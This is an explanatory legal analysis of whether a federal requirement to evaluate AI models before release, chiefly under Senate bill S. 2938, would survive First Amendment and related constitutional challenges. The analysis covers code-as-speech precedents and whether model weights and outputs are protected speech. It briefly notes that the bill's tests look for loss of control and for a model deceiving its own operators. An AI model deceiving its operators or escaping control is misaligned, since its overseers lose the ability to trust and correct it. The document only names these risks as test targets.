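# Constitutional questions raised by requiring federal evaluation before an AI model is deployed

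## What a federal deployment condition requires and how it would be challenged

A federal deployment condition is a legal rule that makes the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model depend on a prior step involving the US government, such as official testing or a permit. Congress has never enacted such a rule for AI models, though several pending bills would create one. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has restrained some releases without such a statute.

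Developers could challenge such a rule on several constitutional grounds. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing a model is speech, a rule that delays publication until the government has examined the model may be a prior restraint. Developers could also argue that Congress left too much to an agency, or that an agency went beyond what it may do when Congress has not acted. They could also object to being forced to surrender confidential material. The strength of each objection depends on what the rule requires developers to do and what it prevents them from releasing.

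### Models, weights and release

An AI model of the kind these bills cover is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output, such as a paragraph, an image or a working program. Programmers write its source code, the readable instructions that lay out the structure of the computation and run it. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. An automated process called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter adjusted through training. The difference between code and weights matters legally because a court that accepts human-written code as speech would not have to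 treat machine-set numbers the same way.

Developers release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send queries through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter them, and the copies cannot be recalled.

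An official can order a hosted model offline at any time, but an order against an open-weight model is effective only before the weights are published. The government can therefore argue that a check before release is the only one available for open-weight models. The publisher can answer that such a check is a prior restraint, and that posting a file for the public is much more like publishing a document than running a service is.

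### Four forms of control

Under a participation requirement, a developer may release its model once it has taken part in testing and handed over the materials the government asks for, whatever the tests find. An approval requirement, also called licensing, keeps the model off the market until an official permits release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a broad version that would require approval to train a model as well as to release its weights or offer API access. This version is modeled on aircraft certification, new drug approval and nuclear reactor licensing.

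In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would also need government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models that fall short of superintelligence, and approval before deploying them. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place.

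Under an emergency-order system, unlike a licensing system, a developer may release a model unless an official finds that particular model dangerous and suspends or restricts it. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. An emergency order may come long after launch, but one issued before launch blocks release just as a refused license does.

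No binding rule requires informal review, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency identifies by their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

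Practice has been less clear than the text. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards after the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In their letter, published as the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked what process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model warrants limits on release or customer access. A developer that wants to sue over informal review must first show that the government compelled anything.

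### What S. 2938 requires

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, is the most useful text for working through these issues. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part. Its operative section has three short subsections.

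The requirement applies to an "advanced artificial intelligence system," defined as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose another definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it. Because the threshold measures the computation used in training, not what the model can do or what its outputs contain, it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

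A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. The bill could therefore cover a small company that downloads a large open-weight model and substantially modifies it, even though the company never paid for the original training. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold but, unlike S. 2938, states that later fine-tuning counts toward it.

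S. 2938 requires each covered developer to participate in the program and to provide, on request, the materials necessary to carry it out. These may include the code, the training data, the weights, the interface or other implementation, and detailed information on the training and architecture. Both duties apply even if no release is planned, so a company that trained a covered model purely for its own use would still have to comply, provided the use was in interstate or foreign commerce.

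The bill also prohibits any person from deploying a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce unless that person is in compliance with those duties. To "deploy" is to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the system outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes releasing an open-source system. The custody language leaves some doubt about hosted access, since the weights behind a hosted model never leave the developer's servers. A court would probably treat hosted access as deployment, because excluding it would exempt most commercial chatbots and defeat the bill's purpose. The definition also has no exception for access given to outside safety testers, whereas the FRONTIER Act excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

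The bill sets a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day, with no maximum, for violating either the duties or the bar. A year-long violation would cost at least $365 million.

S. 2938 does not make a model's release depend on its test results. The program tests models for the likelihood of events such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, or deception of the model's own operators, then gives the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could release the model the day after receiving an alarming report without breaking this law.

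However, a duty to participate could work much like a duty to get approval, because the bill does not define "participate" and gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests. If participating means only enrolling and answering requests, a developer controls its own release date. But if the developer must wait until the department has finished, officials can hold a model back for as long as testing lasts, with no standard to limit them. The first reading fits the text better, since the program is to "offer" testing and ends in a report, not a certificate. Even so, few companies would want to rely on that reading and risk a penalty of a million dollars a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight but still amounts to a de facto regulatory scheme because it compels information and imposes the penalty.

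The sponsors plainly had further regulation in mind, since the bill would require the Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days of enactment, a plan recommending, among other things, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also has a small timing defect. The deployment bar has no delayed start, but the department has 90 days to create the program that developers must join. A court would probably hold that nobody can violate a duty to join a program that does not exist, but the gap could prompt an early lawsuit.

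The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action as of June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

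The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. On December 4, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law might contain.

### Who can sue, and when

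Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), this means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would redress. A developer with a covered model has standing almost automatically, because the statute regulates it directly and imposes fines for noncompliance.

An open-source publisher is in the same position if it trained or substantially modified the model. It is less clear whether S. 2938 covers someone who only reposts another group's weights. The bill's deployment ban applies to any "person", but only a covered developer can "deploy", and a reposter may not be a covered developer unless holding a copy counts as owning the system. If the bill does not cover reposters, they face no fine and have less basis for challenging it in court.

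Customers can sometimes sue as well. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court let consumers challenge a ban on advertising drug prices, reasoning that the First Amendment protects listeners too. The Court narrowed that rule in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), requiring a concrete, specific connection between the listener and the restricted speaker. A hospital with a contract for the delayed model might meet that test, but a member of the public who only wanted to try it probably would not. Customers must also prove that the government caused the delay, which is difficult if the developer had its own reasons to wait.

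A developer can sue without first breaking the law. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) allows a suit before enforcement when the plaintiff intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects, the statute forbids it, and the threat of enforcement is credible. Given the daily fine, most developers would take this route and ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement while the case proceeds. The alternative is to release the model, wait for the government to seek the fine, and argue in defense that the statute is unconstitutional. S. 2938 has no section on judicial review, so the ordinary rules would govern both routes. A judge might still find part of a case premature, hearing a challenge to the deployment bar at once but postponing one about surrendering weights until the department had actually asked for them.

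The FRONTIER Act gives developers an express right to sue over restrictions imposed outside its emergency procedure, while the White House order disclaims any enforceable right. That disclaimer stops a developer from suing to enforce the order's own terms, such as the 30-day limit, but it cannot block a constitutional claim.

### Attacking the statute or one use of it

In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to hold a law invalid as a whole. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff asks only that the government not enforce the law against them on the facts of their case. Facial challenges are much harder to win because, under the usual rule from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger must show that the law would be invalid in every circumstance. In free-speech cases, the challenger need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its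 constitutional ones.

Even the more lenient test is hard to meet. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws about content moderation by social media companies, the Supreme Court vacated two appellate rulings because the lower courts had considered the laws' best-known applications rather than their full range. S. 2938 covers any AI system above the threshold, so a court hearing a facial challenge would have to consider chatbots and published weights alongside, say, a model that controls factory machinery or one that predicts the shapes of proteins. If much of that range involves no speech, the facial challenge could fail even though an open-weight publisher would win a challenge of its own. The law would still apply to everyone else after that publisher won, since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) largely confined injunctions to the parties who sue.

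Some claims avoid this difficulty. An argument that Congress delegated too much power concerns the provision itself, whoever the plaintiff is. And in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court allowed a newspaper that had not applied for a license to bring a facial challenge to a licensing law that gave an official unbridled discretion over expression. An approval requirement is more vulnerable to such a suit than a participation requirement. A court may also strike down one clause and keep the rest. If it struck down the deployment bar in S. 2938, the duty to participate and its separate daily fine could survive.

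### Levels of scrutiny

How closely a court reviews the law depends on what the law restricts. Strict scrutiny applies mainly to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and the government must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. These laws must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the standard for ordinary economic regulation, a court upholds a law if it is rationally related to any legitimate purpose.

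The standard of review may well decide the case. S. 2938 would almost certainly survive rational-basis review, since testing powerful models to inform Congress is a legitimate purpose. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it needs to stop the release of every untested model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those that nobody thinks are dangerous.

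## Whether model weights and code are protected speech

A court applies strict or intermediate scrutiny only when a law restricts speech. The government will therefore first defend a deployment condition by arguing that model weights are not speech, so delaying their release is ordinary product regulation. Courts have not settled this question. The closest precedents concern human-written software, which programmers can read and computers can run.

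### The encryption cases

During the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Exporting it required a license, and posting it on the internet counted as export because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later restated the code as instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish, officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one for the paper, the code and the instructions. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

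In 1996 a federal district judge in California ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code is speech, and later that year she struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint. President Clinton then moved regulation of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules, and she struck those down in 1997.

The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein, two to one. The majority reasoned that people write source code for other people to read. A computer cannot use it until a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. Cryptographers publish source code to state a method exactly and let colleagues test it, much as mathematicians publish equations. The government argued that its rules targeted what the code could make a computer do, not any idea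 in it. The majority answered that expression does not lose its protection just because it also has a useful function.

The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech." The majority said that much software is surely not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. It also relied on evidence from cryptographers and programmers that the government had not rebutted. Snuffle suited the argument unusually well. Its code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. Bernstein had written it partly to make the political point that it was absurd to control encryption but not the missing component. The dissenting judge agreed that scholars sometimes use code to communicate, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to run it. He would have treated exporting it as conduct, while leaving Bernstein free to argue that the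 rules were invalid as applied to him.

On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, less than five months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a new appellate ruling on the First Amendment.

A district court had already rejected another challenge. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a district judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction, reasoning that the government was concerned with what the code did on a computer and not with the ideas it conveyed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after control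 of these exports had moved to the Commerce Department, without deciding the First Amendment issue.

Publishers won their most lasting victory in a case from Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that the export rules covered four of his five programs. He could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code, but he would need a license to export an electronic copy. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is inherently functional.

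In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians can. It took the code's function into account only when weighing the government's reasons for the restriction under intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rule would materially reduce them. Because the rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were valid.

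### DVD locks and printable guns

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a publisher may win the argument that code is speech and still be barred from posting it. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the source code and object code of DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, with an article about them. Film studios sued under a federal statute that forbids distributing tools for defeating copy protection, and a district judge ordered him to take the program down.

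The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech. It said that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. But it upheld the order because the statute applied to DeCSS for its ability to unlock a disc, not for any information it conveyed to a reader. The judges distinguished code from a blueprint or a recipe, which has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act. A computer can run a program for someone who understands none of it, and the same is true of model weights.

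The newest appellate ruling concerns files for making guns on a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including one for a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department restricted them under its export rules. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to suspend that restriction, but the majority did not decide whether the files were speech. The company later settled with the federal government, but New Jersey's attorney general then threatened it with legal action, as the Richmond law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts. New Jersey also made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer.

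On February 12, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit unanimously ruled against Defense Distributed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The judges held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code with "no actual or intended expressive use." The company had listed many kinds of file in its complaint, from plain text about gun laws to technical design formats, without specifying which of the technical files were ready to use in a 3D printer. It had also declined the district court's offer to let it add facts. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether any particular file was speech.

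Observers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group, treats it as confirmation that states may restrict such files. That overstates the decision, which rested on a thin complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. A lab that sues to publish weights should explain in its complaint what each file contains and what people learn from it.

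The case may not be over. The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear it (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company asked the Supreme Court for review in August (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*), and in September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Such an order usually means at least one justice is interested, although the Court turns down most petitions. If it takes this one, it could decide only the petition's other question, a procedural dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas.

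### What binds a court today

The Supreme Court has never decided when computer code is speech. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, *Corley* binds those in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the New Jersey gun ruling binds those in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. *Karn*, a trial court's decision, binds no other judge. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is not binding on any court, though lawyers still cite it for its reasoning.

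Most of the largest American AI developers are based in California and could usually sue a federal agency either there or in Washington, D.C. Neither place has a binding appellate decision that settles whether model weights and code are protected speech, so judges would have to choose between the Sixth Circuit's method and the Third Circuit's. The Sixth Circuit asked whether people use source code to exchange ideas, and considered the code's function only when testing the government's justification. In the Third Circuit, if a file's only use is functional, the court doesn't test the government's justification at all. Weights could be denied protection under either method, but the Sixth Circuit's is much better for a publisher because even a modest expressive use might be enough to make the government justify its rule.

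### The case against protecting weights

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes source code from weights. Anyone with some knowledge of Python can follow the code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer cannot look at the resulting weights and say what they mean. People load weights into a computer to run the model and rarely use them to communicate with one another.

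Model weights are far larger than Snuffle. At 1,000 numbers to a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages, and reading them all would still not explain the model. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also note that no human writes weights. They claim only that AI safety laws do not necessarily violate the First Amendment, not that weights fall wholly outside it.

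Rozenshtein also borrows an example that the legal scholar Orin Kerr used against *Junger*. The best way to teach someone how a new padlock works may be to hand them the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech about itself, and the distinction between speech and conduct would disappear. On this view, a researcher can learn a great deal from a set of weights without the weights being speech, just as one can learn from a lock or a specimen.

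Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights*. They regard weights as mainly functional and sharing them as conduct. They distinguish this from any right to receive a model's outputs, which a court could recognize without treating the weights as speech. Rozenshtein allows a similar exception where a restriction on weights keeps people from using a model at all. He also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he expects the government to win if its reasons are important and unrelated to the protest, and the rule is no more restrictive than necessary.

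### The case for protecting weights

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes the algorithms in a running AI system, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts have often let governments restrict instructions for doing harmful things, so he expects algorithms to receive only intermediate scrutiny. The weights of a large language model encode patterns from a huge body of human writing. He calls these weights pure speech and would apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of such models. His argument covers only language models, and he assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data gets.

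He answers the charge of unreadability by arguing that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable in raw form. Nobody can read a song from the pits on a compact disc or see a photograph in the bytes of an image file, yet a ban on distributing either would plainly restrict speech. Speech also does not have to carry a definite message, since the First Amendment protects instrumental music.

Paradis also relies on the choices developers make before training begins about which data to include or leave out and how much weight to give each part. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would respond very differently from one trained only on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated compiling and arranging other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms carry out the choices. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, extends the point beyond data to the goals developers train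 a model to pursue and the limits they place on its answers.

The compact disc comparison is weaker than it looks, because playing a disc recovers the song someone recorded, whereas running a model does not recover its training data. The model produces new text in response to a user's request, and may give different users contradictory answers. Paradis concedes that models abstract their source material far more than ordinary file formats do, but sees no reason in existing doctrine why that should matter. A court could easily find one, since the disc is speech because of the song a listener gets back.

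The argument from editorial choice is harder to dismiss. Developers do make editorial choices, sometimes to give a model a point of view. The government could reply that S. 2938 does not tell them what data to use or what opinions a model should express. But a law that required newspapers to wait for an inspection before printing would burden editors even if the inspectors never changed a word. Much therefore depends on whether weights are the edited work itself, like the newspaper, or only a carefully designed machine. Part of the argument's premise has also weakened since 2024, because developers now do much of their training by having models attempt tasks and rewarding success. A record of attempts at programming problems looks less like an edited anthology than a collection of essays does.

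### Object code, compressed text or a machine part

Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive although its elevator shafts and foundations are not. They admit that the expressive and functional parts are harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce expression. Paradis would instead give weights more protection than algorithms, because he looks at where the content came from rather than whether engineers can read it.

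In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit took no position on whether object code is protected, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had given the judges evidence of object code's expressive uses. They even left in place an order that covered object code, since they could not exclude it without rewriting the regulations. Mark and Scher, who liken weights to object code, misread the case as refusing that protection. The comparison is also imperfect, because a compiler derives object code from a readable program that a person wrote, and weights have no readable original. The training code and data help explain how the weights came about, but not what any one number does. If protection depends on readability, weights have a weaker claim to it than object code.

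The view of weights as compressed text has some truth, and Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data. A publisher of weights could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records sold for marketing, in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. But a drug company could read those records and learn what a doctor prescribed, while someone who opens a file of weights learns almost nothing until a computer has processed it. People also download language models to have them write, program or answer questions, and seldom to consult the training data.

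The comparison with a machine part best fits how most people use weights. A weights file does nothing on its own, just as Snuffle could not encrypt without its missing component. But the software needed to run common types of model is free and widely available, so for most users the weights are the last part they need. The comparison leaves out that this machine produces language, which may give its users rights of their own even if the part is not speech.

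Publishers would do best to show how researchers use weights. In a letter defending open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argued that publication lets a wide community examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Researchers can also trace which parts of a network contribute to an answer, or alter weights to remove a behavior. The *Bernstein* majority relied on this kind of evidence about cryptographers, and courts applying the Third Circuit's test consider actual and intended uses. A court with a detailed record of scientific use might well decide that a set of weights was not purely functional.

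Kerr's padlock analogy still limits that argument. Biologists study bacteria and edit their genes, but mailing a live culture to a colleague is not speech merely because the colleague will learn from it. Research use most strengthens the claim to speech protection when the publisher uses the file to communicate something specific. Suppose a scientist claims that changing a few thousand weights removes a model's ability to give instructions for making a poison, and posts the original and altered versions so that others can check. The files are then part of a scientific argument, much like the data behind a chart. A company that releases a general-purpose model for millions of people to run has a weaker claim, even if some of them are scientists.

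Under current law, Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about ordinary commercial releases, but not by enough for Congress to rely on it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

### Posting a paper, code and weights together

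Suppose S. 2938 becomes law. A lab trains a language model above the bill's threshold, declines federal testing, and posts a technical paper, the source code and the weights on one web page. A court would probably treat the three differently.

The paper is speech because it explains the lab's methods to other people in words, equations and charts. It would still be speech if a rival could use it to build a similar model. S. 2938 would not stop the lab from posting it, because the bill bars releasing a system, and a description of a system is not itself a system. If officials tried to block the paper anyway, courts would view the attempt with the hostility they reserve for prior restraints.

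The source code is probably speech too. A trial judge in Ohio would have to reach that conclusion under *Junger*, and *Corley* supports it in New York. A judge in New Jersey might first want evidence that people read the code as well as run it, which the lab could easily supply. It would be harder to decide how much the code's function justifies restricting it. Courts may never have to decide that under S. 2938, because code without weights does not give anyone the trained model, so the lab could probably post the code alone without deploying anything.

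The lab would have the most trouble showing that the weights, which the bill is meant to hold back, are protected speech. The government would argue that nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. The lab would describe its choice of training data and submit statements from scientists who study weights. Posting the weights beside the paper would not help much. Corley published DeCSS beside an article and still lost, and in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court rejected the idea that people can turn conduct into speech simply by talking about it.

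A judge might rule that the weights are not speech. A more cautious judge might assume, as the judge did in *Karn*, that they have some expressive content, and then apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the government has a good enough reason for the restriction that is unrelated to that content. This approach would avoid a broad ruling on a fast-changing technology, but the government would have to defend the bill with evidence. The lab could still argue that a restriction that applies before publication needs more justification than intermediate scrutiny requires.

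The scientist who posts original and altered weights to prove a finding would have a stronger case than the lab. But S. 2938 makes no exception for that kind of research, so a scientist who substantially modified a model above the threshold would face the same duties and fines as the lab.

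## Whether blocking a model restricts the speech of its developer or users

A developer could lose the argument about weights and still have a First Amendment claim based on the model's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their leading models through hosted access and don't release the weights. If S. 2938 stopped one of them from launching a model, the public would lose the answers, essays, pictures and programs that the model would have produced.

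Those outputs look like speech, but a plaintiff must show that withholding them violates some person's rights. The model has none. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat argued that they did not need a business license to exhibit him. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in a footnote that Blackie was not a person and had no free-speech rights. A challenge to a deployment condition therefore must rest on the rights of the developer or the user. A user might claim a right to speak with the model's help, or just to hear what it produces.

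### The developer as editor

Developers would rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting the ability of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts. A majority of the justices explained that a company makes expressive choices when it decides what its main feed will carry, even though other people write the posts. Barthold concedes that this explanation was, strictly speaking, only guidance for the lower courts, because the Court sent both cases back on other grounds.

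He still thinks it covers the choices developers make in training a model. In early 2024, Google's Gemini briefly generated images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. Critics treated the images as Google's opinions about diversity, and Google changed the system, much as a publisher might after complaints about its editing.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately to ask whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model determines which posts those are. She left the question open. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without applying the company's own content standards. Whether a human has made an expressive choice is even harder to decide for a chatbot, because nobody wrote its answers.

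Barthold thinks it is a mistake to look for a human choice behind each output. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade who had admitted almost everyone and edited nobody's message. Similarly, Jackson Pollock did not choose where every drop of paint would land. In Barthold's view, it is enough for protection that people made choices somewhere in the process and that the end product is expressive.

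Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), replies that the outputs do not communicate anything from the developer. The designer of a political video game builds it to convey a message, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model wants it to produce text on any subject, including ideas that the company's engineers have never considered or would reject. GPT-4 could, for example, describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that probably nobody at OpenAI had anything to say about. He argues that training a model to be helpful and civil does not make its outputs the developer's speech, just as teaching a child to be kind does not make the child's remarks her mother's. In his view, the developer's corporate status does not change this, since he reads *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) as giving corporations speech rights only because the people behind them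 have those rights.

Each writer has chosen examples of model output that support his position. When a model refuses to write racist propaganda or gives a balanced answer about abortion, the developer has often decided in advance how it should respond, and some developers publish long documents explaining those decisions. No one made a comparable decision about how the model should answer a question about rootworms. A court could reasonably treat the refusal as the developer's expression and the facts about rootworms as no one's expression, but a bar on deployment blocks both.

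### The user as speaker

People also use models to express themselves. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, imagines a law against AI-generated statements that criticize the president. He argues that such a law would regulate the person who prompts a model for the statement, and that the AI is only that person's instrument. He would say the same of a filmmaker who uses AI to produce images.

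Salib thinks few uses fit that description. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. If a friend had written the poem, nobody would attribute the mistake to Salib. A user who posts the poem adopts it as their own speech, but a rule about what models may generate applies before then. He makes an exception for someone who asks a model to repeat their own words, though simpler software could do that.

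He would still give users some protection. He compares a model used to correct a draft or think up ideas to paper, a loudspeaker or a television cable, which speakers need but which are not themselves speech. Courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on such tools. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and their coauthor Peter Henderson would go further and fully protect AI as a tool for speaking, as courts protect the internet.

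The haiku is an easy case for Salib because he contributed almost nothing to it. Many other users supply a model with their own facts and arguments, reject several drafts and keep the one that expresses what they mean. An immigrant who uses a chatbot to turn notes in broken English into a letter to the editor is speaking through it in any ordinary sense. But her right to publish the letter is different from a right to use a particular company's newest model to write it.

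### The user as listener

Barthold relies most on the right to receive information, because it does not depend on a human author. The Supreme Court has upheld that right for householders visited by Jehovah's Witnesses with leaflets, and for a man who kept obscene films at home. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold argues that Americans' right to read a foreign government's propaganda implies a right to read a machine's answers.

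Sunstein draws on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment rights as a foreigner outside the country, but the Court accepted that the case involved the rights of the academics who wanted to hear him. Sunstein infers that the government must justify silencing even a speaker without rights if Americans want to listen. He admits that no court has settled whether this reasoning extends to AI.

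The academics lost, however. The Court required only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for refusing the visa. Salib concludes that the right to listen is weak when the speaker has no rights, and that the government may restrict AI outputs for any genuine and legitimate reason. Sunstein answers that Congress has unusual power to keep foreigners out, so the case is a poor guide outside immigration.

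Salib cites two more cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Court stopped the government from deporting a foreign labor organizer over his publications. Salib reasons that, since this case and the previous one both concerned immigration, the organizer must have won because he lived in the United States and had speech rights of his own. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not concern immigration, the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with prisoners they had chosen.

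Sunstein has the stronger argument. The Supreme Court drew on the lenient *Kleindienst* standard again in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned entry restrictions and religious discrimination and involved no listener's right, suggesting that the leniency comes from immigration law. *Pell* arose in a prison, where judges defer heavily to officials. The foreign publishers in *Lamont* had no more rights than Mandel, yet their American reader won. Salib explains *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The opinion partly supports him, because the Court stressed that people would be afraid to ask for such mail, but the Court held that the law violated the addressee's own First Amendment rights.

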